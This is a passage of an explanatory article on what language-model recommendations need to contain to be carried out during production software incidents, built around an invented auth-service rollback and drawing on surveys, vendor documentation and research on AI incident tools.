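# Actionable language-model advice during production incidents

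## Production incidents and the engineer who responds

A production incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a software service in production, meaning the live system that people use rather than the copies on which engineers develop and test. Incidents are common. In a 2026 survey of 2,575 IT leaders and practitioners by New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software, more than a third of organizations had a high-impact outage at least once a week (Young, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*).

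Engineers who run such services usually take turns being on call, which means they must respond when a service fails, at whatever hour. Palcuie's 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, describes the harder rotations, in which an engineer gets a page (an urgent phone alert) at 3 a.m., another at 4:30 because a different database has broken, and then has a team meeting at nine. Palcuie works on reliability at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and has started asking Claude about an incident before opening the monitoring dashboards.

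### A deployment goes wrong

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) describes an experiment on language models' advice that uses a small, invented incident. A company runs a service called auth-service, which logs people in. At 14:23 UTC the team deploys version 2.4.0, replacing the running program with a newer one. Afterwards 45% of requests to log in or renew a login fail, and the time within which 95% of requests finish rises to 13 times what it was.

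The service keeps a pool of open database connections and reuses them because opening a new one for each request is slow. It is a busy time of day, and 85% of the pool is now in use. The previous stable version, 2.3.0, went live 48 hours earlier. The engineer who has just been paged does not know the recorded solution, which is to go back to 2.3.0 and check the connection pool's configuration.

### Detection and triage

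Engineers usually learn of an incident from telemetry, which consists of the logs, metrics and traces that a running system produces about its state. A log lists individual events, such as a failed login. A metric is a number measured over time, such as the share of logins that fail each minute. A trace follows one request through every service that handles it.

An alert is a rule about such data. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer's account of how the company deals with failures in the pipeline that tests its code, gives the example of a rule that pages someone if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes, unless a deployment is known to be under way. The auth-service failure is far past that threshold, but the exception could still prevent the page because the failure began with a deployment. Alerts also miss some incidents altogether. NeuBird AI (2026), a vendor of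 AI tools for incidents, surveyed 1,039 operations professionals and found that 78% of organizations had had at least one incident in which no alert fired.

The engineer next does triage, judging how serious the fault is and who else is needed. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running services, recommends a response in proportion to the harm. A fault that affects one user, who has a way round it, does not justify an all-hands emergency, but one that affects almost half of all logins at a busy hour may well do so. The on-call engineer can normally call in colleagues without asking anyone. In a large incident, somebody else may then be the one who approves risky steps, because Google's *Incident Response* recommends a clear line of command and defined roles.

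### Diagnosis

Engineers diagnose an incident by guessing at causes and testing the guesses against telemetry. Working systems tend to keep working until something changes, so Google's chapter suggests looking at the most recent change, which makes version 2.4.0 the obvious first guess for auth-service. The new code may be taking connections from the pool without returning them. But a pool that is 85% full still has room, and unless it fills up in bursts between measurements, it cannot by itself explain why so many logins fail. A slow database would also raise the reading, because each request would hold its connection for longer. The engineer can check whether the errors began at 14:23 and whether other services that use the same database have slowed down.

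Sometimes an incident has nothing to do with the latest change. In Google's chapter, a customer's application slowed almost tenfold on a Saturday, when nobody was changing the application or its platform and the last releases were days old. In other cases, there are too many recent changes to easily tell which one is responsible. Palcuie describes a company where new versions, configuration edits and feature flags (switches that turn code on or off without a new deployment) go out constantly, so staff keep a list of the big changes to compare with the start time of an incident.

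During diagnosis, the engineer mostly reads data about the system, usually without restriction. Palcuie, however, cannot see customers' personal data and has to bring in another team to follow up a suspicion about particular accounts. Tests that change the running system need more care because they can make the problem worse or the evidence harder to interpret. Google gives the example of turning on detailed logging, which may add to the slowness the engineer is trying to explain.

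All this work aims to find the root cause, the fault or change that produced the incident. The research survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on, and allows for more than one. Palcuie distrusts the idea of a single root cause, arguing that a bad release does damage only because the company's processes let it through.

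### Mitigation before explanation

Mitigation means an action that restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. According to Google's chapter, engineers in a major outage should resist the instinct to look for the cause first and instead get the system working as well as they can, much as student pilots learn to keep the aeroplane flying before they troubleshoot it. While doing so, they should save logs and other evidence if they can do it quickly.

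Mitigating an outage before investigating it reduces how long users have to wait. An O'Reilly article on mitigations, written with Google, compares two responses to the same outage. In one, the engineer applies a mitigation soon after the page, which stops the harm, and investigates afterwards. In the other, users go without the service while the engineer investigates, looks for the perfect fix and applies it. The article therefore recommends preparing "generic" mitigations, such as moving traffic to another region, adding capacity or blocking a user whose requests crash the service. These help with many kinds of failure and do not require the engineer to fully understand the one at hand.

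The most common of these is probably rollback, returning a service to an earlier version or configuration. The engineer can put auth-service back on 2.3.0 with only a reasonable suspicion of 2.4.0, before understanding what happened in the connection pool. The rollback also tests that suspicion. If the errors stop, the deployment probably caused them, and the engineer can look into the pool's configuration once people can log in again. If the errors continue, the engineer has lost a few minutes and can look elsewhere.

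That assumes the rollback is harmless, and O'Reilly's article warns that far too many teams learn otherwise only from an outage. The new version may have changed stored data in a way that the old one cannot read. Some quick recoveries also do not last. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release slowly fills its memory. A restart restores the service's speed for a while but leaves the fault in place. A rollback removes the fault, but the incident is over only when the backlog of work has also cleared.

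Companies differ in what they let an engineer do at this point. Anyone on call can take some actions by pressing a button. O'Reilly's article suggests that new team members should have to practise the mitigations before they get production credentials. At Anthropic, every code change needs approval.

A team may have a runbook, also called a playbook or troubleshooting guide, with written instructions for diagnosing or mitigating a kind of incident it has seen before. A runbook for auth-service might give the exact rollback command and name the graph to watch afterwards. Google's *Incident Management Guide* says that up-to-date playbooks speed up the response significantly, as long as the people on call know about them. Keeping playbooks up to date is hard because the service keeps changing.

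After the incident, the team writes a postmortem, a review of what failed, how they found it and how to prevent it from happening again. Palcuie has Claude draft these from the incident's chat channel and meeting transcript. The drafts read well but focus too quickly on one cause, so the team has the model mark uncertain points, and a person resolves each one before the document becomes official. This check matters because models use old postmortems when they advise on new incidents.

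### Where a language model's advice comes in

Palcuie advises engineers to give the model the query behind the alert and access to the monitoring data, rather than start from an empty chat. The model can then break the numbers down by region or error type and compare them with last week's. On New Year's Eve, when Claude's own service was returning errors, the model traced them to about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images, then to some 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and concluded that this was fraud. Without the model, Palcuie would have filed a bug for the engineers responsible instead of calling the account-abuse team.

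The same talk also describes a case where the model gets the cause wrong. When Claude's servers lose a cache of saved intermediate results, they have to redo the work, so internal requests double just as errors appear. The model has repeatedly looked at a graph of this and concluded that demand has grown and more servers are needed. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times, but he expects that a newcomer to the team would believe it.

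A model can also start work unprompted when an alert or incident opens. At Anthropic, the first analysis arrives a median of 14 minutes after the incident opens. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a feature flag someone had switched on that morning. A colleague switched it off, and three minutes later the model confirmed that errors were back to normal. Anthropic is writing about its own product and gives no figure for how often the first analysis is wrong. The pipeline also serves Anthropic's own engineers. Fourteen minutes is a long time when customers cannot log in, and an engineer who followed Google's advice might well have rolled auth-service back before the analysis arrived.

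The model may also draft the mitigation itself. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to propose a change from permission to execute it. A system that is only allowed to propose changes can write the rollback of auth-service as a change request, ready to submit. The engineer then reads it, corrects it and decides whether to submit it.

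In each of these arrangements a person acts on what the model produces, whereas an autonomous agent makes the change itself and then checks the result. Bilal and colleagues place such agents at the top of a scale that starts with read-only assistants, and few systems in the research literature are far up it. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 gave advice for a person to judge and carry out, and six more could gather their own evidence but not change anything. Only two could change a running system, both within tight restrictions.

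Vendors are more ambitious. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NeuBird AI introduced a product in December 2026 that makes an AI agent the incident commander, though the company's description still includes customer approvals. Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, quoted in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), would limit AI to read-only access during incidents. Long argues that any write access powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous, and that incidents are confusing enough without having to undo a machine's bizarre decision.

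### How widely engineers use it

Engineers now routinely ask AI why a system broke. Splunk, another monitoring company, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, and 62% said they frequently rely on AI agents for this (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*). More than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right. Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports that 86% detect problems faster thanks to agents, but 14% said that recovery had become slower. Engineers also spend time checking an agent's reasoning before they trust it, which they call the "verification tax".

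Far fewer organizations let AI act on its conclusions. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 decision-makers, found that 84% were comfortable with AI recommending a fix and 52% with AI carrying out the whole repair alone. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports findings from the monitoring company Riverbed that 77% of respondents' organizations did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval, and that only one in five ran automated IT operations.

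These companies all sell software for this work, so their adoption figures may well be too high. The answers also differ by role. In NeuBird AI's survey, 74% of executives said their organization was actively using AI on problems with alerts and outages, compared with 39% of engineers. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey in mid-2025, found that nearly three-quarters of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with AI suggestions during incidents, and that managers were more comfortable than the people who do the work. Palcuie, who has ample access to Claude, says it cannot yet take over the on-call rotation.

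Usually, a person still reads the model's suggestion while the service is down. If the suggestion is to investigate recent changes to auth-service, it is sensible but leaves the engineer nearly all the work. If it is to return auth-service to version 2.3.0, and it includes the command, it is actionable, meaning the engineer can carry it out as written, without further investigation. It may still be wrong, because the command may not fit this system, version 2.3.0 may no longer be safe to run, or the fault may lie in the database. Before typing anything, the engineer has to know both whether they can carry out the advice and whether they should.

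## What a recommendation must contain to be carried out

Engineers have long worked from written instructions during incidents, so complaints about runbooks are a good guide to what a language model's advice needs. The *Introduction* to Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* credits playbooks with "roughly a 3x improvement" in mean time to repair, compared with improvising. The chapter gives no data, so the figure amounts to an estimate by people with long experience running large services.

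*AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied about 4,800 of Microsoft's troubleshooting guides over four months, using engineers' clicks to tell which guide they opened for which incident. In the two most severe classes of incident, mitigation took about 13 hours on average with a guide and 19 without. The guides may account for only part of the difference, because teams tend to write them for recurring faults, which are probably quicker to fix anyway because they are familiar. For the most severe class alone, the paper reports 36 hours with a guide and two without, yet calls this an improvement, so the two numbers are presumably swapped.

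They also sorted 428 comments that engineers had left on the guides. Nearly a third were about missing information, such as steps, examples or a person to contact. Broken links made up 13% and incorrect information 11%. Comments about incorrect information came with 23 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, compared with six for comments about missing information. Engineers apparently mind a wrong step more than a missing one, though people who comment on a guide are mostly unhappy with it.

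According to *FixItFlow* (2026), which describes a system that drafts guides from past incidents, guides take teams substantial effort to write and still do not cover every incident.

In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 92 of these guides from nine Microsoft teams and found that a step typically has a title, a description that may include commands or queries, an expected outcome, and a rule for choosing the next step from that outcome. They also checked the guides line by line for defects, including ambiguous references, missing parameters and steps that nobody could act on. The runbook in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) adds an annotated history of related tickets, so the engineer can see what happened last time.

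Even a good guide has blanks, because its author wrote it before the incident. One of the Microsoft guides opens with a 51-line query, and the engineer has to copy 11 values into it from the incident report before running it. A language model with access to the incident report could fill in those values, which may be the most useful thing it can add to a good guide.

### The parts of an executable recommendation

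A complete recommendation has nine parts. The table gives them for the rollback of auth-service, with invented details where Drammeh's scenario has none.

| Part | For auth-service | What the engineer must find out if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Roll back | Which kind of remedy fits the fault |
| Target | auth-service, in production | Which service to change, and in which environment or region |
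| Version or value | 2.3.0 | Which earlier version last worked |
| Exact command | One line, given below | Which tool to use, its syntax and the names it expects |
| Precondition | 2.4.0 has not changed stored data that 2.3.0 must read | Whether the action is safe in the system's present state |
| Expected effect | Failed logins fall from 45% to their usual level within five minutes | How much improvement to expect, and how soon |
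| Confirmation | The graph of failed logins, and the version each server reports | Where to look for the improvement |
| Undo | The same command with 2.4.0 in it | How to get back if the rollback makes things worse |
| Risk | Servers restart at a busy time of day | Who else the action could harm |

Suppose the company runs auth-service on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The command might then be:

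`kubectl -n prod set image deployment/auth-service auth-service=registry.example.com/auth-service:2.3.0`

This command names the production environment, the service and the version. A shorter command, `kubectl -n prod rollout undo deployment/auth-service`, goes back to whatever ran before. If a colleague has edited one of the service's settings since 14:23, that may be version 2.4.0 with the old setting, and the engineer will have restarted a busy service for nothing. The longer command replaces the program but does not change any configuration that the team stores elsewhere, so if they changed the size of the connection pool along with the release, the engineer has to change it back separately.

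A recommendation must state its expected effect and where the engineer can check for it. Without a stated effect, an engineer who looks at the right graph and sees 30% of logins failing three minutes after the rollback cannot tell whether the recovery is slow or the diagnosis was wrong.

An engineer can carry out advice that gives the action, target, version and command. The other five parts help the engineer decide whether to run the command and what to do afterwards. Not every reader needs all nine parts. A team with a rollback button does not need the command, and an engineer who rolls this service back every month knows which graph to watch. But the engineer on duty may never have touched auth-service, and the model usually cannot identify the reader.

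### What current products include

AWS Ops Agent, an Amazon product recently renamed from AWS DevOps Agent, investigates incidents and writes mitigation plans. Its documentation uses the phrase "actionable mitigation plans" for plans with specific actions to resolve the incident, check that the fix worked and reverse it if necessary.

An AWS guide to reading the plans from a terminal gives the most detailed list of what they contain. Each plan has an action, the reasoning behind it, a risk assessment, and commands that contain the real identifiers of the customer's resources. The steps usually come in five phases: the engineer records the present state, confirms that the system is still broken, applies the fix, confirms that it worked, and reverses it if it did not. The plan also specifies a permanent fix to the files from which the company builds its infrastructure, because the next deployment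 could otherwise undo a repair made by hand. Generating all this takes between 90 seconds and three minutes after the investigation. An AWS blog post adds success criteria, which correspond to the expected effect, so together the two descriptions cover all nine parts.

Neither list mentions who is allowed to run the command, and a complete plan can fail without that permission. Since 25 August 2026, AWS's agent has been able to carry out parts of its plans once an operator approves each change. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, broke two test systems on purpose and asked the agent to repair them. In one, the agent could not restore a deleted firewall rule as planned because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the other, the agent added a missing network route after approval and the application recovered. People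 have the same problem when they receive a good command for a system they can't access.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent writes much shorter proposals. In Microsoft's sample, memory use on a service called prod-api reaches 94% at 3:47 a.m. The agent recommends a restart and gives three pieces of evidence: memory has been climbing since 1:30, there have been no recent deployments, and a restart resolved a similar problem in January. Below that are buttons to approve or deny the restart. After approval, the agent restarts the service and reports that memory is down to 42%.

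An engineer can take this in within seconds, which helps a lot at that hour. But the sample has no entry for risk or for undoing the action. A restart is irreversible and may cut off requests that the service is handling. Memory may also fill up again, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the payment service, and the restart in January suggests that it will. The engineer has to think of both points unaided before acting. Microsoft and AWS are also describing their own products, and a list of fields doesn't show that the agent fills them in correctly.

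### Rewriting "investigate recent changes"

Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so a model that always answers "investigate recent changes" will usually be right. The engineer looking at auth-service already knows this and needs to know which change to investigate.

Suppose the company has made 60 changes in the past day, including deployments, configuration edits and feature flags, and each takes three minutes to check. These numbers are invented to show how each rewrite shortens the search.

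| Advice | Changes still open | What the engineer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate recent changes | 60 | Decide what counts as recent, find the changes and check them |
| Investigate today's changes to auth-service and the systems it depends on | 8 | Check eight changes |
| Investigate changes to auth-service between 14:00 and 14:30 | 2 | Compare version 2.4.0 with a configuration edit made at 14:05 |
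| Investigate the deployment of version 2.4.0 | 1 | Decide what to do about it |
| Roll back auth-service | 1 | Choose among three older versions and find the command |
| Return auth-service from 2.4.0 to 2.3.0 with the command above | 1 | Check the precondition and run the command |

Checking all 60 changes could take three hours, compared with 24 minutes for eight and six minutes for two. The configuration edit can be ruled out because logins kept working for another 18 minutes after it. That leaves one change, but the engineer still has to choose an action, a version and a command, which the last two rewritings specify. Drammeh's experiment measures differences of this kind with a numerical score.

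Each narrowing relies on an assumption about the system, and a wrong assumption can remove the real cause from the list. If the company's phone app team had switched on a feature at 14:20 that makes every phone log in again once a minute, that change would be among the 60 but not among the eight, because auth-service does not depend on the app. A good recommendation therefore includes its reason, in this case that logins began to fail when version 2.4.0 went live, so that an engineer who knows about the app can object.

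"Check logs" is even less useful than "investigate recent changes". Engineers keep logs to diagnose failures, and Google's chapter assumes that nobody reads them until something else prompts them to. The page that alerted the engineer has already done that, so a trained engineer will open the logs with or without the advice. Reading one such line wastes only a few seconds. If the model gives ten suggestions and the useful one is seventh, reading takes longer, and some readers will give up before they reach it. The advice hardly helps a newcomer who had not thought of the logs, since a service may write a dozen of them and the advice does not specify which one to open or what to look for.

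### Standard mitigations and insufficient evidence

Standard mitigations such as rollback, adding capacity and draining traffic (directing it away from a faulty group of servers) can be good advice, although they also sound generic. For example, AWS says its agent may suggest rolling back a code change that makes a service use its database inefficiently, or raising a database's write capacity when the database is rejecting data because it has reached that capacity.

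An engineer cannot carry out even a standard action without a specific target. A rollback needs a service and a version, draining needs a location, and extra capacity needs an amount. Google applies this rule strictly when it tests its own agents on recent incidents. A mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the recorded one exactly, down to the program and version, so an agent that suggests only a "rollback" gets no credit (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, *AI in SRE*).

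A standard mitigation also needs its own risk assessment, because its risk depends on current conditions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that draining a group of servers may be low-risk normally but high-risk at the region's peak, since the remaining servers have to absorb the traffic. Rollback is becoming riskier as AI speeds up coding. If dozens of changes have gone out since the last good version, rolling back removes all of them, possibly including a security patch. Google's approach is to switch off only the faulty feature where possible, or to have AI quickly write a small fix. For auth-service, the engineer would want to know what else went into version 2.4.0 during the 48 hours since 2.3.0.

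When the evidence does not support any mitigation, the model's output should state this specifically. For example, "The data fit either a connection leak in 2.4.0 or a slow database, and no one has yet compared response times in other services" identifies two possible causes and the comparison that would separate them, whereas "The problem may be due to several factors" gives the engineer nothing to work with. AWS's agent is supposed to flag such ambiguity. When Google's agent cannot find the cause, it passes the incident to a person with the full history of its investigation, so that the person need not start again. The Microsoft guide with the 51-line query can also end without a conclusion, and an engineer then takes over.

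### When to recommend a test first

When the cause is uncertain, the best advice may be a diagnostic step. The step is worth the delay only if its result could change what the engineer does. Even then, trying the mitigation most likely to work may be quicker.

A rough calculation shows when to test first. Let *p* be the probability that version 2.4.0 is at fault, *C* the minutes lost if the engineer rolls it back and it is not, and *t* the minutes a test takes. Rolling back at once loses (1 − *p*) × *C* minutes on average and testing first takes *t*, so the engineer should test first if (1 − *p*) × *C* is greater than *t*. If *p* is 80% and the test takes three minutes, testing first is better only when a mistaken rollback would lose more than 15 minutes. A simple rollback of auth-service probably would not, so the engineer should roll back without testing. If 2.4.0 has changed stored data,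 a mistaken rollback could lose hours, and the test is clearly worth three minutes. The calculation assumes that the test always gives the right answer, and a less reliable test is worth less.

A diagnostic step has to specify which data to look at, which query to run and which result would favour which hypothesis. "Check the database" specifies none of these. A better version for auth-service would be: "List the database connections that auth-service is using and what each one is doing. If most are running no query, 2.4.0 is probably failing to return them to the pool. If most are in the middle of long queries, suspect the database." It should also include the query itself, so the engineer does not have to write one during an outage.

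Microsoft's guide for drops in availability, which Mao and colleagues reproduce as a flowchart, links every result to a next step, so engineers know why they are collecting each piece of data. The engineer first finds the most common error and checks it against a list of known ones. If it is new, they look for a deployment in progress and compare the error with the code that has changed. If the error comes from a recently changed file, they roll back the deployment. Otherwise, they compare the service's availability with that of a service it depends on, and if both have fallen together, they pass the incident to the other service's team.

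In an invented example from AWS's blog post, a shop's checkout slows down at a busy time, and an agent considers three possible causes. It rules out a configuration change made 20 minutes earlier, which affected only how much detail goes into the logs, and the payment provider, which slowed down only after the checkout did. It names the pool of database connections as the root cause because the pool was 94% full and had filled up just as the trouble began. The agent was right to rule out the first two, but its third conclusion is weaker, because a slow database could also have filled the pool, as with auth-service. The agent could have checked what was using the connections.

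This kind of advice seems to save time. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving on-call engineers a likely cause of the incident and suggested steps for verifying it cut the mean time to mitigation by 10%, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Google's book credits playbooks with a far larger, threefold improvement, but the 10% figure comes from an experiment and measures what the suggestions add for engineers who already have playbooks.

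### Specific statements that give no order

Advice is specific to the extent that it narrows things down, and directive if it contains an instruction. "Version 2.4.0 leaks database connections" is specific because it identifies one version and one fault, but it contains no instruction. "Roll something back now" is an instruction that leaves out what to roll back. "Return auth-service to 2.3.0" is both specific and directive.

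Some tools deliberately provide mainly status information. One Google tool intercepts an alert before it reaches the engineer and spends about two minutes adding facts, such as recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents, each with a link to its source. It may suggest possible causes, but it emphasizes what the engineer can verify, and it cannot change anything. Theofilos Papapanagiotou of Amazon, in the talk *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP* (2025), asked for a similar card, ready within 30 seconds of the alert, that shows the service, its region and owner, the last deployment, and recent changes to configuration and feature flags. Papapanagiotou argues that engineers spend their time finding their way around tools rather than reasoning. The card saves them that search so they can reason about the incident themselves. For any action that changes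 the system, Papapanagiotou wants a preview of the effect, a reason, a link to the ticket and a person's confirmation.

Status information suits a reader who knows something that the model does not. An engineer who remembers that 2.3.0 has a security hole can respond to news of leaking connections by switching off the leaking feature instead of rolling back. A directive spares the reader from working out what to do, which helps someone who does not know the service, but if the model has chosen the wrong action, the reader has less information with which to notice the mistake. The two forms combine easily, with the facts first and the recommended action after them.

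*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes such a combination, used by the team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because answers from one of the AI models that Kiro offers were stalling halfway through. An agent investigated and had a brief on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. According to the brief, customers were affected, and the cause was either a bug or a problem with scaling capacity. The agent had ruled out the other hypotheses, and it recommended a next action with supporting evidence. Every claim linked to the query that produced it. The engineer only had to decide whether to escalate the incident or deal with the bug, and told the agent which in a single sentence.

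Somarouthu does not say which option the engineer chose or whether it was right. Escalation is the more actionable of the two because it is a routine procedure that someone can complete in a minute. "Address the production bug" could mean anything from a rollback to a week of programming, so an engineer who chose it at 2:46 would still have needed a target, a version and a command. The brief had covered nearly all of the diagnosis and perhaps half of the mitigation.

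The team learned to keep these briefs short after early versions of the agent posted all their working where customers could see it. The content was accurate, but readers found it noisy. The agent now puts one short post there and the details in a separate log. Because "confident half-answers cost more than wrong answers", as Somarouthu writes, the agent also has to test and rule out competing explanations before it states a conclusion, and this rule helped the team more than any model upgrade.

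## Where the names, versions and commands come from

A language model's general knowledge comes from text, mostly public, that its makers collected before a cut-off date. That text includes a lot about Kubernetes, so a model can write a correct `kubectl` command from memory, but it includes nothing about the company that runs auth-service. The service's name appears only in the company's own code and dashboards, version 2.4.0 is minutes old, and the version to roll back to will be different next week. Without access to these facts, a model can only guess or give general advice, such as rolling back to the last stable version.

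Some guessed version numbers are right because version numbers follow a pattern. For example, 2.3.0 is an obvious guess for the release before 2.4.0, but the team could just as well have released 2.3.1 in between. The engineer cannot tell from the advice whether the number came from a source or was a guess.

*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong guess by GPT-4o about a failure on one of Microsoft's AI computing clusters. A program could not open a network device called mlx5_1. GPT-4o blamed faulty hardware and suggested confirming this with `ibv_devinfo`, a standard tool for such devices. On that type of machine, the tool is unavailable inside containers even when everything is healthy, so an engineer who tried it might have taken its failure as confirmation. The machine has eight fast network cards for data and one ordinary card, mlx5_1, for control traffic, and a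 user had mistakenly listed mlx5_1 among the fast ones. GPT-4o had no access to what Microsoft's engineers knew about the purpose of mlx5_1.

### Retrieval and tool use

The missing facts have to be in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. An engineer can paste them in, but during an outage it is quicker for software to add them through retrieval or tool use.

Retrieval means finding documents that resemble the question and adding them to the prompt. A program first splits the company's documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an incident opens, the program converts the alert the same way and adds the passages with the most similar lists to the prompt. The model then has the details somebody wrote down in those passages, such as a command in a runbook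 or a version number in a postmortem.

Tool use lets the model query the system. The model writes a request, such as a log search, and a program outside the model runs it and adds the result to the prompt for the model's next step. For auth-service, the model might request the version running on the servers, get back 2.4.0, and then request the version they ran before. The results are current, but they cover only what the model requested and had permission to access.

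RCACopilot, an early system at Microsoft, combined retrieval with queries that engineers had written in advance. In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested it on a year of incidents in the company's email service. For each type of alert, engineers build a "handler", a fixed sequence of queries that collects logs, error traces and counters. GPT-4 summarizes the results in about 120 words, and a retrieval step adds up to five past incidents, each with the cause engineers assigned to it. The model then picks the past incident most likely to have the same cause, or answers that the current incident is new, and explains its choice.

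RCACopilot's model produces a label, such as "HubPortExhaustion", but no commands. Any mitigation step, such as restarting a service, comes from the handler, where an engineer put it. When the paper appeared, more than 30 Microsoft teams had used the handlers, some for over four years, but the language model was new and handled only email incidents.

### The alert and live telemetry

The name "auth-service" comes from the alert, which also lists the failing addresses and the error rate. These details show where the symptom is, but the fault may be elsewhere.

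One of Microsoft's email alerts reported only failed connections to a server. The handler's data showed that a single process was using 14,923 of the machine's 15,276 UDP sockets (endpoints for network traffic), so none were left for looking up addresses. Chen and colleagues measured how much such data helps GPT-4 name an incident's cause, using a score from 0 to 1 that is close to the share of incidents labelled correctly. GPT-4 scored 0.379 with only the alert's text about the present incident, 0.689 with the handler's diagnostic data instead, and 0.766 with a summary of that data. It had access to past incidents each time, so the difference comes from the information it had about the system's present state.

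More data did not always help. When the researchers added the alert and the handler's other output to the unsummarized data, the score fell from 0.689 to 0.440. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they ran all their diagnostic scripts and gave GPT-4o the full output. Trivial fluctuations in the test results easily misled the model, and it overlooked the important ones.

Newer models can search the telemetry themselves. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 90 recorded faults, with up to 5.6 million rows of data per fault, and gave every method the same information. Averaged over inexpensive 2026 models, a single call with a prepared package of evidence ranked the right component first in 65% of cases. A model that wrote its own database queries did so in 73%, and the coding agent Codex, which wrote its own analysis programs,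 did so in 77%. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex reached 87%.

One of their cases shows how an alert can point to the wrong service. In an online shop, a service called inventory became unreachable. It recorded no errors because no requests were reaching it. The errors appeared in cart, the service that calls it. The model with database access searched the logs and found 1,291 lines recording refused connections from cart to inventory. It then checked that inventory's traffic had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

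Bi and colleagues ran the same case through their reconstruction of the system in *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to follow written procedures. The system selected a general procedure with no step for reading logs and wrongly identified cart as the cause. An engineer who trusted that answer could have rolled back cart with a correct command without fixing the problem.

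For auth-service, live telemetry provides the request failure rate (45%), the share of connections in use (85%) and, if the servers report it, the version number (2.4.0). Telemetry can be incomplete or inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues mention traces that record only a sample of requests, missing logs, and clocks that disagree. If the database's clock were five minutes behind, a slowdown that began just after the deployment would seem to have begun before it.

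### Deployment history and the service catalogue

When the engineer is paged, the servers are already running 2.4.0, and their current state no longer shows that the previous version was 2.3.0. The model gets that number from the deployment history, which records the service, version and time of each release. It looks up which version of auth-service was running before 14:23.

This works only if somebody keeps a history of changes. *Give Your Agent Context Before You Buy an AI SRE* (Libman, 2026) lists change history as the usual gap in the information that teams can give a model. Kubernetes deletes event records after an hour by default, and many changes never produce an event. It keeps a service's earlier configurations for a while so that it can undo a deployment, but those don't record changes to feature flags or the database.

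Libman's company, Skyhook, sells a tool that fills this gap, and tested it on 50 faults in a live Kubernetes system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, diagnosed each fault twice, once with a command line and `kubectl`, and once with read-only tools that returned a list of current failures, a timeline of changes, related parts of the system and the relevant log lines.

| | Command line and `kubectl` | Prepared context |
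|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, out of 50 | 45 | 46 |
| Average time to a diagnosis | 191 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Average time when every server reported that it was healthy | 326 seconds | 79 seconds |

Both runs had access to the system, so the test does not measure how much access helps. Its result suggests that a capable model can find nearly all the facts itself if allowed to look, and that giving it the facts in advance mainly saves time. Both runs missed the same three faults, including one where another component rewrote the servers' memory limits at startup.

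The service catalogue lists the services the company runs, where each one runs and who owns it. A dependency map, which software can build from traces, shows which services call which others. For auth-service, the two supply the environment (`prod`), the database behind it and the team to call. Both go out of date quickly. Zhao and colleagues point out that services, versions, servers and owners are separate things whose relationships change with every deployment, and call for a versioned record of them. A model using last month's map could send the engineer to a database that auth-service no longer uses.

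The full rollback command for auth-service draws on most of these sources. Its parts, in order, are:

| Part of the command | Where the model gets it | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl`, `set image` | Training data | The company may deploy through another tool, which later reverses changes made by hand |
| `-n prod` | Service catalogue | The company may have several production environments |
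| `deployment/auth-service` | Live query | The deployment may have a different name from the service in the alert |
| `auth-service=` | Live query | This is the name of a container, and the team may have called it something else |
| `registry.example.com/auth-service` | Live query for the program now running | The company may have moved its older versions |
| `2.3.0` | Deployment history | The previous version may have been faulty too |

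The name "auth-service" occurs three times, for a deployment, a container and a stored program. A model that has seen only the alert would probably use the same name for all three. That guess would often be right, because teams tend to reuse names, but nothing in the alert guarantees it.

### Past incidents

Suppose auth-service also leaked connections last spring, and the team recovered by rolling back to version 2.1.4. The postmortem is useful because it suggests a rollback, but it is also risky because it contains an exact version number that is now badly out of date.

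In RCACopilot, adding examples of past incidents raised GPT-4's score from 0.026 to 0.766, with the same summary of the present incident. But a correct answer had to match the label that Microsoft's engineers had chosen, and without examples the model had never seen those labels. When a full disk crashed many processes, a kind of incident RCACopilot had not seen before, it answered "I/O Bottleneck", which is close to the engineers' later label, "DiskFull", but does not match it. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning the team's labels. That is useful, since the model has the same difficulty with the names of services, but it is less impressive than learning to diagnose incidents.

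The result also depends on which incidents the program retrieves. Chen and colleagues found that 94% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days, so they ranked past incidents by both likeness and age:

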